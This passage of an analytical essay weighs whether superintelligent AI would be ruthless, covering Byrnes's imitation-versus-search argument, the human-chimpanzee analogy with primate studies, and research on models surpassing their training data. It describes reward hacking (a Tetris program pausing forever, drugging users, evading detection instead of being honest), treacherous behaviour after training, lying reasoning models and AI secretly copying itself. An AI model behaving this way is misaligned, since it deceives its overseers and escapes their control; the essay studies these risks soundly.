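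The first is imitation, in which a model learns what a skilled person would do in many situations and then does it. Because most of the people it copies are not ruthless, the model isn't ruthless either. In February 2026, Byrnes believed that almost all of language models' ability came from imitation, though whether he is right depends on how much they gain from reinforcement learning.

The second is consequentialist search. Byrnes calls the methods that rely on it "ruthless-ifiers" because they make an AI pursue even harmless-sounding goals ruthlessly. An AI rewarded when a user is happy may learn to make the user's happiness as probable as possible, if necessary by drugging the user. A penalty for lying gives the AI a reason to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. Researchers who worked on reinforcement learning before language models became dominant have many such stories. In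 one, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever so that it could not lose.

The difference between these two sources of ability matters because an AI that learned through rewards could read everything people have written and remain indifferent to them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queuing. You learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. You now know how to get ice cream, but you have no reason to join the queue unless you already like it. Most people's inborn social drives would lead them to pick up more than the facts. An AI without those drives would treat human behaviour purely as information, much as a hunter works out what an animal wants in order to kill it.

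A pretrained language model avoids this problem because it imitates people without needing a desire to, so it reproduces human kindness along with everything else. Byrnes sketches how he thinks later training changes this behaviour. In his sketch, some of a model's nice behaviour after pretraining is reliable, a smaller share would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and much of its other behaviour is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but it can't change the ratio of reliable to treacherous behaviour because raters can't tell the two apart. Training on verifiable rewards then favours whatever succeeds, which Byrnes thinks increases the treacherous share. He gives no measurements to support the sketch. He bases the last step partly on his general argument about search and partly on reports from heavy users that newer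 reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones.

From here Byrnes reaches an either-or:

- Either language models will always depend mainly on imitation. They will then never get far beyond human knowledge, and developers will eventually build a superintelligence by some other method, which will have to use consequentialist search.
- Or somebody will find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge. This will require giving them the full power of consequentialist search.

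Ruthlessness follows by default in both cases. Byrnes expects the first, in keeping with his forecast of more brain-like AI.

The qualification "by default" matters because Byrnes thinks human brains also run on reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. He therefore thinks a solution probably exists, and is looking for a reward that would do for an AI what social instincts do for people.

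The weakest part of the either-or argument is its assumption that ability can come only from imitation or search. When a commenter asks for the argument behind this assumption, Byrnes replies that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is reasonable only as a guess about the present state of the field. Another commenter points out that people learn much from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor an especially ruthless search. An AI might also draw on both sources at once, so Byrnes needs a reason to think that search would eventually displace what the AI had learned by imitation.

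### The sealed box

He gives his reason as a thought experiment in the comments under the same essay. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would have made the kind of progress that humans made between 30,000 BC and today. Humans developed science and industry in that time without anyone giving them training data, and with the same brain design they started with.

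The models would need somewhere to keep their discoveries, which could be the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. Byrnes doubts this would work, because models struggle with large, tightly connected bodies of ideas that their training didn't cover. He asks readers to imagine a model from before linear algebra was invented. It would have to learn about matrices, determinants, eigenvectors and much else only from notes in its context window, and then answer hard questions about them.

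The other possibility is to keep updating the models' parameters, which requires some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If the models kept every idea they judged correct, a few mistakes would get through, later work would build on them, and over the centuries the accumulated errors would make the work useless. Byrnes concludes that the models would need some test of their ideas against reality, which amounts to an objective to pursue. As they learned more from this objective, the influence of human text would shrink to almost nothing.

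Byrnes is persuasive about dilution. If nearly everything a system knows comes from inside the box, it would be strange to rely on the first few months of its education to keep it kind. It is less certain that testing a system's ideas would make it ruthless. A proof checker, for instance, accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones, and models could learn from it for centuries without being rewarded for deceiving people. Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 2* that an AI can do almost any task better if it secretly copies itself across the internet and gathers resources. But that gives the AI a reason to do so only if it cares enough about the task to look for help outside it, and whether training on proofs would make it care that much is disputed.

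### Imitating how people discover things

A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thinks Byrnes misdescribed the problem. The commenter argues that humans in the box would invent writing and science, so a perfect imitation of them would too. If language models could not, that would mean they imitate people badly, not that imitation has a limit.

The commenter therefore asks whether a model could learn to imitate how humans discover things, social instincts included. People invent things because they want results, so the imitation would involve consequentialist search, but affection and shame would restrain that search as they do in people. The model might train on long records of people at work, or it might need only short examples and a good system of notes, like a group of competent adults who forget everything after an hour but write obsessively.

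Byrnes replies that models can imitate a person at a given moment but not the way that person changes. A model can write like "Joe today", and like Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes thinks a model that read the diaries of a thousand people who spent a month learning the subject would learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody had invented yet.

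Byrnes is equally doubtful about the forgetful note-takers. If a long succession of capable adults from a century before linear algebra each worked on it for one hour, left notes and got fired, none of them would get far enough to add to the subject, however good the notes were, because becoming comfortable with a new set of concepts takes longer than an hour. He may be right about people. But a model reads far faster than a person does, and developers can measure how much unfamiliar material it can absorb from notes.

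Other commenters accept that a model would have to keep learning but doubt that it would lose its character. One suggests that developers could keep character training at a fixed share of what the model learns. The model could also judge each change to itself by the values it already had, roughly as people do when a new experience strengthens an old conviction. This commenter puts the chance that human-level AI would stay nice above 50%, but is less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes thinks the objective would eventually override the model's character, because it supplies the results that keep the learning on course, but neither he nor the commenter has experimental evidence.

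The person who proposed imitating human discovery is fairly pessimistic. They expect that language models with more reinforcement learning and better memory could probably fill the box, but that developers would probably make them ruthless by accident. They therefore suggest a possible route between Byrnes's two alternatives without predicting that anyone will take it. Developers would have to deliberately train models on how people discover things, and rewarding the discoveries themselves may be easier.

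### Where the two arguments contradict each other

In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes rejects Yudkowsky's predictor argument as an account of present models, and cites the actress as an example of what is wrong with it. When humans predict something, they decide separately what to do about it, depending on what they want. An actress also has her own reasons for giving a performance. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky wrongly assumes that language models work the same way. A pretrained model's prediction becomes its output, so nothing in the training requires a hidden performer with separate aims. He adds that models still don't behave exactly as people do, because of post-training and because they sometimes respond to unfamiliar situations in ways that no person would.

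This is a good objection to using the actress analogy for a model's motives, but a weaker one to using it for the model's methods, because a model could produce its predictions directly, with no aims of its own, and still calculate them in ways that no human brain uses.

Yudkowsky and Byrnes also disagree about what prediction can achieve. Yudkowsky sees nothing in the task that would stop a model from surpassing people, whereas Byrnes expects a model that depends on imitation to stay fairly close to what people already know. Both could be right, since a task can reward abilities that no model ever acquires. But if prediction alone did produce a superintelligence, it would be a third source of extraordinary ability, separate from copying people and pursuing goals, and Byrnes would be wrong that there are only two. If he is right about copying, models trained on human text have more in common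 with people than the predictor argument allows, at least for now.

Someone who finds both arguments attractive can't simply treat them as cumulative, because evidence for one is often evidence against the other. They can still consistently think that one or the other must be right and that humans are in danger either way. Good behaviour from today's models shows how the arguments conflict. If Yudkowsky is right, we can infer little from it about the system behind the character. If Byrnes is right, most of it is genuine, though it is still weak evidence about AI that gets its abilities in another way.

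Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's arguments also lead to different expectations. Yudkowsky's implies that better prediction should by itself give models abilities that none of the writers had, and that researchers should find methods inside models that look less and less human. Byrnes's implies that models should stay mild while their ability comes from imitation, and should do worse the further a task is from anything people have written. It also implies that their good conduct should decline as more of their ability comes from rewards.

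Byrnes discussed some of this in early 2026 with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira had once expected that an AI would be hard to direct even for a task like making a cup of coffee, because it would try to optimise the universe along the way. He was surprised to find that Anthropic's coding agent did long and difficult jobs, then stopped and waited for the next instruction. That experience fits Byrnes's account of current models better than Shapira's earlier view. Byrnes admitted that he would probably not have guessed how much language models could do, but he maintained that they struggle in areas that books, the internet and specially commissioned data do not cover.

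When a commenter asked Byrnes what might change his mind, he named three results that could confuse him, which he considers a weaker reaction than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model from scratch on verifiable rewards, with no pretraining, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed mild after so much reinforcement learning that its chain of thought no longer resembled any language. And he might be confused if reinforcement learning produced answers that the pretrained model had something like a 1 in 10^100 chance of giving, however cleverly anyone sampled from it.

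## How much humans share with chimpanzees

The reply from human data focuses on what humans never learned from chimpanzees, but it leaves out what the two species share by descent. This table compares humans' relationship to chimpanzees with an AI's relationship to humans, assuming the AI has become stronger than people.

| | Humans relative to chimpanzees | AI relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Common descent | Yes. Their last common ancestor lived 6 to 7 million years ago. | No. People build it. |
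| Learning from the weaker party's records | No. Chimpanzees keep no records. | Yes, mainly through pretraining on human text. |
| Selection by the weaker party for usefulness | No. Chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. | Yes. Developers reward useful behaviour and drop models that disappoint them. |
| Shared language | No, though each species understands some of the other's signals. | Yes. Models read and write human languages. |

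Humans share only one of the four things in the table with chimpanzees, and it is the one AI lacks. AI has the other three, which humans never got from chimpanzees. One commenter under *Are We Their Chimps?* suggests that today's language models are the real chimpanzees to a future superintelligence, and that people are more like its gods. The commenter adds that humanity's gods have had little success getting humans to do what they want.

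### Gestures that people and apes share

Apes gesture on purpose. A chimpanzee that gives itself a long, loud scratch in front of a companion usually wants grooming. Researchers work out what a gesture means by finding the response that makes the ape stop gesturing.

*Towards a great ape dictionary* (Graham and Hobaiter, 2023) tested whether people with no experience of working with primates could understand ten common gestures. In an online game, each player watched 20 short videos, half of chimpanzees and half of bonobos. The videos showed only the gesture, so players could not see how the other ape responded. Players chose from four possible meanings, so guessing would score 25%. The 5,656 people in the analysis scored 52.1% from the video alone and 57.3% with a one-line description of the situation. They failed on only one gesture, shaking an object, which can mean "let's have sex", "groom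 me" or "move away".

The players had some help from a drawing next to each video that highlighted the movement, and food was visible in some clips of one ape stroking another's mouth. Graham and Hobaiter don't know why people did so well. People may have inherited the system of gestures, or they may work out the meanings because apes have similar bodies and want similar things. Either way, a good part of the understanding would come from common descent. AI doesn't share that descent, so it would have to learn about such signals from what people have written and filmed.

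Adults rarely seem to make these gestures, so Kersken, Gómez and colleagues (2018), in *A gestural repertoire of 1- to 2-year-old human children*, studied children just beginning to talk. They filmed seven children in Uganda and six in Germany, aged about 11 to 21 months, and recorded 52 kinds of gesture. Chimpanzees use 46 of these (89%), and gorillas use another four. No other ape is known to use the remaining two, a wave of the hand and a quick pull of the arm towards the body.

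The 89% overlap is between toddlers and chimpanzees of all ages. If we count only chimpanzees under five, it falls to 54%, although Kersken and colleagues had fewer observations of these chimpanzees and may have missed some gestures. *Early communicative gestures in human and chimpanzee 1-year-olds* (Bard and Kishimoto, 2022) compared small groups of both species at 12 to 14 months. It found no significant difference in how often the infants made shared gestures, but each species made more of its own typical gestures.

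Kersken and colleagues also found one very large difference. The toddlers reached or pointed towards some other object or person in 164 of their 680 gestures, while wild chimpanzees did so in only 4 of 4,397. In children, these gestures predict when language will begin and how large their vocabulary will be. The two species therefore share much in how they ask for things, but much less in the behaviour that leads to language.

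### Whether apes can understand people

Most of this evidence concerns what humans understand about apes. The chimpanzee comparison depends on what apes understand about humans, because premise 4 is that the weaker party cannot understand the stronger one. Several experiments directly test whether apes can make sense of a human.

Apes understand a fair amount about others. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) lists some abilities that earlier experiments found. Apes can tell a deliberate act from an accident, and they go for food that a dominant rival can't see. They can also infer from someone's expression which food that individual has chosen.

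It is harder to show that apes know when somebody is mistaken, and for years they failed tests of this. Then, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed apes films in which an object was moved while a man was away, and tracked where the apes looked. When the man returned, apes of three species looked towards the place where he would wrongly expect to find the object.

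The apes might only have learned a rule that people search where they last saw something. To rule this out, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, showed each of 47 apes one of two cloth screens. The screens looked identical from a distance, but up close one was opaque and the other see-through. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man sees an object go into a box, then hides behind the screen while a character in an ape costume takes the object away. Only apes that knew the screen as opaque should expect him to search the box where he last saw the object, and only those apes looked at it for longer than chance would predict. However, only 30 apes contributed to the comparison between the groups. Chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time, and the groups did not differ in where they looked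 first.

Measuring where someone looks is also an unreliable way to detect such understanding, even in humans. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), many laboratories tested whether people's eye movements distinguish someone who knows a fact from someone who doesn't. They did in 703 adults but not in 521 toddlers. Results from 30 apes therefore support only tentative conclusions.

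In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) had three bonobos watch someone hide food under one of three cups. The bonobos could eat the food only if a human partner found it. The partner either saw the hiding through a window or an opaque barrier blocked his view. The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when he hadn't seen where the food went.

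Tauzin (2025) replies in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* that the bonobos may simply have learned when pointing gets them food. During practice rounds, the partner always saw the food and always revealed it, so the bonobos had no need to point. A partner who hadn't seen the food would find it only a third of the time without the bonobos' help. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the experiment, but the bonobos could have picked up the habit of pointing in earlier dealings with people.

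Another experiment casts doubt on what many researchers had taken for a basic difference between the species. When a person points to one of two containers to show where food is, toddlers understand, but chimpanzees usually choose at random. An influential explanation is that chimpanzees can't grasp that somebody is trying to help them. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that chimpanzees looking for food were not paying attention to the human.

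Researchers gave nine sanctuary chimpanzees a key that would open one of two boxes, one of which held tools for getting grapes. When the experimenter pointed silently, the chimpanzees chose correctly in 53% of trials. When she also called the chimpanzee's name and imitated chimpanzee food grunts, they chose correctly in 73%, between the usual scores of children aged 14 and 18 months. When she grunted and looked at the box without pointing, they chose correctly in 46%. The study was small, and nobody knows which of the added sounds made the difference, but it suggests that decades of tests may have underestimated how well chimpanzees understand people.

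Dogs generally follow a human's pointing better than apes do. Melis and colleagues note that some researchers credit domestication for this, while others dispute the comparison. If domestication is the reason, selection by people can produce a sensitivity to human signals that close kinship with humans does not. In that respect, AI is more like dogs than like humans or chimpanzees.

Chimpanzees can probably understand much of what a person is doing in front of them, such as reaching for a box or offering help. But none of these experiments suggests that a chimpanzee could connect a surveyor walking through the forest with the road built there two years later.

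### Vinding's argument from language

Vinding attributes this inability to the lack of symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas, teach them and improve on them. Vinding calls the arrival of such language a zero-to-one step, because a species can go from no theories to some only once, and after that it can only improve them. A superintelligence might know far more physics than people do, but people would still know some, whereas chimpanzees know none.

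Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who similarly argues that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. Vinding also quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a computer built around a star. People can use physics to calculate how much it could compute and how long its messages would take to reach another such machine.

Knowing the limits of a mind is different from foreseeing its plans, however, as one of Vinding's own examples shows. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the weaker player's average score per game:

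expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference / 400))

Magnus Carlsen reached a chess rating of 2882, the highest of any human, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. Vinding argues from these numbers that human ability varies widely, since a beginner rated 300 is much further from Carlsen than Carlsen is from perfect play. But with a gap of 718 points, Carlsen's expected score against the machine would be about 0.016 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. That is equivalent to about three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games. Carlsen would know the rules, the machine's aim and roughly how good it could possibly be, but he couldn't reliably predict its moves, because then he could play them himself.

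Outside chess, people don't have a complete list of allowed moves. Nobody can use the speed of light to predict which company an AI will found or whom it will ask for help. General theories are more useful for predicting broad patterns. For example, Vinding uses what economists know about growth to argue that a single AI is unlikely to suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. That forecast could be right even if nobody could predict the AI's next action.

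Vinding's argument also assumes that no later step will be as large as the one to language. This is hard to check, since a species without language could not have foreseen what language would make possible. Hanson would answer that abstract thought is general enough to describe very different minds, including much more capable ones. He may be right about the general nature of such minds, but people who feared a takeover would want to know their particular plans.

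Language gives people another advantage over chimpanzees. Nobody can explain a road to a chimpanzee, but people can ask questions about what they don't understand. A chess player who didn't foresee a machine's move may understand it once someone explains it. An AI could explain a plan in the same way, provided that its explanation matched its actual reasons.

### Why kinship did not protect chimpanzees

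Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, and researchers have studied them intensively for decades, but this has not kept them safe. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2016) classes the species as Endangered because of poaching, disease and habitat loss from human activity, and expects its population to keep declining. According to the World Land Trust, a conservation charity, chimpanzees have been in this category since 1996.

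The western subspecies is in a more serious category, Critically Endangered. *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%* (Kühl, Sop and colleagues, 2017) estimates from nest counts that its numbers fell by 80.2% between 1990 and 2014. The causes listed include farming, mining and other extraction, new infrastructure, civil conflict and poverty. None of these requires hostility towards chimpanzees, since people wanted land and resources where chimpanzees lived.

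*Are We Their Chimps?* nevertheless finds hope in the relationship. Its author expects a superintelligence to see humans as its forerunners and identify with them, so that its drive to preserve itself would extend to them. When a commenter remarked that chimpanzees don't have many rights, the author cited Jane Goodall, the primatologist who campaigned for chimpanzees. Her example shows that a more capable being can care about a less capable one. But the commenter doubted that she cared because she was especially intelligent, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists.

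The author replied that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about much more. That extra attention would help if neglect were chimpanzees' only problem. Another commenter objects that people care much more about other things, and would happily trade away chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and self-determination to get them. Chimpanzees lose their home when a forest becomes a plantation, even if its owner has attention to spare for them. When interests conflict, the weaker party's fate depends on how much its interests count, and a few people like Goodall have not been enough to make chimpanzees' interests prevail.

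One participant in the discussion concludes that identifying with humans is neither necessary nor sufficient for treating them well. People can value a creature they regard as entirely separate from themselves. They can also identify as human and still harm other humans, with whom they share language and written records as well as ancestry. This harm counts more strongly against the inheritance view than the treatment of chimpanzees does, because AI also shares language and written records with humans.

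Likeness can still help, because it makes sympathy easier and because someone who understands what a chimpanzee wants can look after it better. But it doesn't ensure that the stronger party will give something up for the weaker party's sake. That requires norms or motives that persist when sparing the weaker party is inconvenient. Chimpanzees never had a chance to give humans such motives, whereas developers can try to give them to AI, so we can learn little from the fate of chimpanzees about whether developers will succeed.

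Even if it does, people might not like the result. The nine chimpanzees in the pointing experiment live in a sanctuary, where people protect and feed them but also decide how they live.

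## Whether imitation alone is capped at human ability

If there is an imitation ceiling, an AI that only copies people can't gain the kind of lead over them that humans have over chimpanzees. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. They added that people's actions reveal little of the thinking behind them. For example, someone might solve a problem by noticing an analogy with another field, and a record of their actions would be a poor guide to how they thought of the solution.

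They acknowledged that an imitator could outperform people by acting faster and by smoothing out inconsistencies in what people do. Smoothing can make a model much better than everyone it learned from.

### Sampling and voting

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. Suppose that k experts, f_1 to f_k, produced the training data, and that R(f) is the average score that f earns on some test. A model f̂ achieves transcendence if

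R(f̂) > max( R(f_1), …, R(f_k) )

which means that it scores higher than the best of its experts. Zhang and colleagues assume an ideal learner with unlimited data, whose probabilities match the data exactly. If every expert contributes equally to every question, the model's probability for each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score is then an average too:

R(f̂) = ( R(f_1) + … + R(f_k) ) / k

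A model that learns from several experts and answers by sampling from its probabilities will score the average of their scores. That average can't exceed the best expert's score and can be lower, so the model never achieves transcendence. If it learned equally from players who score 50, 60 and 70, it will score 60.

But nobody has to use a model that way. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks an answer. At a temperature of 1, it picks each answer with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answer, and close to zero the program picks it almost every time. If a model has learned to give Canberra a probability of 0.7 as Australia's capital, the program is right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time if it always picks the most likely answer.

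Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the experts. Suppose three chess players each find the best move 60% of the time in any position, and otherwise choose another move at random. A model that samples from what it learned from them also finds the best move 60% of the time. But the best move has a probability of 0.6 in every position, so a model that always plays the most likely move finds the best move every time.

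If the three players voted once on each move, the best move would win a majority only about 65% of the time. The model does better because it learns how often the players choose each move, which is like asking them thousands of times. For the same reason, a model trained on a single expert can outperform that expert, provided that the expert's errors are random.

Voting makes play worse when the players share an error. If all three players make the same mistake 60% of the time and otherwise find the best move, sampling gets the best move 40% of the time, but voting always picks the mistake, so the model would play worse than any of the people it learned from.

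### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained three small models, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their training data did not include the board, the rules or anyone's rating. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

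At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 95%, so the first model would beat almost everyone whose games it was trained on. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the players in its data, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. By Stockfish's estimates, the lower temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This makes sense if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders. Different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes the blunders and keeps the sensible moves.

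The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data had too little variety. They think random errors largely explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. If so, voting can't remove the weaknesses that keep 1500 players from reaching 2000, because those players all share them.

To check this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in the same position, on a scale from 0 (everyone plays the same move) to 1 (every legal move is equally common). Variety fell as the rating limit rose, which supports the explanation. But they had only three sets of games, and the measure covered only positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. It is also possible that a small network playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500 whatever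 it learns from.

The same effect may occur elsewhere. A commenter on the forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* believes that the weaker Maia chess bots, which learn from human games at a fixed rating, play much better than that rating.

The chess result refutes the ceiling as Leike and colleagues worded it, but in the way they allowed for. It gives little support to fears of superintelligence, and Zhang and colleagues say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not. Weak players often choose the most likely move in a position, and the model is stronger than they are because it chooses such moves consistently.

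### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way to outdo every individual in a group. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways and tests them in an invented world. This world is a network of facts about fictional people, places and things, so no model could know the facts beforehand. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about it. Each expert held some true beliefs and, in most of the experiments, some false ones.

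The first way, skill denoising, again works like a vote. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from all of them and always gave its most likely answer got more than 80% of the facts right. When it sampled its answers instead, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. A true belief held by a fifth of the experts can win the vote because the other experts' errors are spread over many different false answers.

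Outside a simulation, people often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know well. A model can still surpass them by skill selection if people write mostly about what they do know. Imagine a lawyer who is right about law 90% of the time and about codes 30% of the time, and a cryptographer with the opposite record. Each scores 60% on a test divided equally between the two subjects. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from the text will be right about law with probability

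0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

and equally often about codes. It beats both experts by 24 points without any vote. The proof that sampling never beats the best expert doesn't apply, because it assumed that every expert contributes equally to every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts, whoever writes more about a question must on average also be the better one at answering it. In their experiments, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew just 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

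Skill selection probably explains much of what makes chatbots impressive. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that an AI as good as the leading expert in every field would be far more capable than any one person, even if it never combined the fields. No individual has that breadth, though a large enough group does.

Skill generalization concerns questions that no expert could answer. Suppose one expert knows who composed an anthem, and another knows where that composer was born. A model that learned from both could say where the anthem's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on single facts. They also included 80,000 combined facts that some expert did know, to teach the model the form of the question. On combinations that no expert knew, it scored 34%. Guessing answers that are common for each kind of question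 would have scored 20%. More varied wording raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%.

This is a modest advance on voting. The correct answers were nowhere in the training text, but anyone who had read both experts could also have given them. Abreu and colleagues say that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", which presumably means acquiring an ability that none of the sources had.

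Even so, the experiment poses a problem for *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), which restates the ceiling as a mathematical bound. The bound depends on the support of the training data, which is the set of input-output pairs that have a probability above zero in the data. The paper treats certain failures outside the support as inevitable, but Abreu and colleagues deliberately chose test questions from outside it, and their model answered many of them. The claim is more convincing when limited to experiments whose outcome depends on a quantity that nobody has measured and that doesn't follow from anything known, because no amount of reading will reveal that outcome.

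### What some conceivable human could write

People could also write many things they haven't written yet. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider how to use a very good text predictor safely. They treat a prompt as evidence from which the model infers what kind of world and author would have produced it. A user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report the researcher writes a year later. To predict the report, the model would have to work out what the researcher would discover.

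This method is limited to what some conceivable human or group of humans could do. Hubinger and colleagues take this to mean anything that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. A model that reached this limit would produce work that no actual group has produced, while still only predicting what humans would do.

If a prompt describes text that no group of people could have written, the most likely author is an AI, and a good predictor will write what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model might predict a malicious AI. Human ability therefore limits what people can safely get by having a model predict humans, but it doesn't limit the model itself, which might well be able to predict something cleverer than any human.

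Another comment on the forum post illustrates the difference with the example of a prompt that announces a thoroughly checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that was still open at the time. If the model predicted that such a proof might one day appear online, its best continuation would be a valid proof, even if nobody who wrote the training data could have produced one. Hubinger and colleagues would want to know whether the model was predicting the work of a mathematician or an AI.

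One precaution they discuss is removing all AI writing from the training data, in the hope that the model will then never predict an AI. They see serious problems with this, including the risk that some AI writing would slip through. Removing it has also become much harder because developers now deliberately add so much synthetic text to their pretraining data.

It is uncertain how close a real model could get to the human limit by prediction alone. If Byrnes is right that a model can't imitate how people come to understand a subject that is new to everyone, the method would fail on the projects where it would be most useful. Hubinger and colleagues mostly describe what a sufficiently accurate predictor could do, so their argument can't establish whether prediction training will produce one.

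### Predicting the position of Mars

All these ways of surpassing people rely on human knowledge, but people also write down things they don't understand. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* uses the example of games between chess programs. If the internet contains many of these games, a model can reduce its loss by learning to play as well as the programs, even if a person typed the moves. The post doesn't claim that a model would succeed.

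Yudkowsky and Soares give a more ambitious example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the web supplement to their book. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used these records to show that planets move in ellipses, which helped Isaac Newton find the law of gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has read only texts from before 1602 and has to predict each position of Mars that Brahe wrote down. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the AI helped it predict when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards. To predict the records well enough, the AI would need to understand something about how the planets move that Brahe never worked out.

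Planetary orbits illustrate the same point as Yudkowsky's factoring example, but they also let researchers test what a network learns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted a planet's next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

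They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, according to which the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m_1 · m_2 / r²

where m_1 and m_2 are their masses and r is the distance between them. They gave the network a small amount of further training in predicting the force itself. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law that best fitted the predictions. For one sample of solar systems it found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m_1)), in which distance plays no part. It found a different and equally senseless law for each of the other four samples. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

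Vafa and colleagues saw something similar with networks that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When they trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were the same as those on the real one. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

These results support part of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. The orbit network could predict planets' positions, the task in their example, so it would have surpassed Brahe as Kepler did. It didn't go on to discover the law of gravitation, as Newton did. In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares cite this kind of result as a sign that language models were not quite ready to surpass the humans they learn from, but they maintain that nothing prevents it in principle. They drafted the page in early 2025 and have since added that AI has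 begun to do new mathematics, although by then developers were training models with verifiable rewards as well as imitation.

### Why the network stopped at Kepler

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the network's design caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two. The network had to learn which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Because it couldn't measure distance accurately, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

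Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added small errors to the positions during training so the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. It now predicted orbits more accurately but still didn't use Newton's law. Given 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Like Kepler, it fitted a curve to the whole orbit and extended it.

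They then let the network see only the last two positions. Two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse directly, but they are enough for Newton's method. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and the step Δt is short, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. With this restriction, the network encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999.

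A standard kind of network can represent Newton's law, but Liu and colleagues got it to do so by limiting it to two positions, a number they chose because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because small errors affect a whole curve less than they affect a calculation from two points. Rewarding accurate prediction would therefore have favoured Kepler's approach over Newton's. The restricted network also might not pass the original test. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues checked whether a network used such knowledge in a new task.

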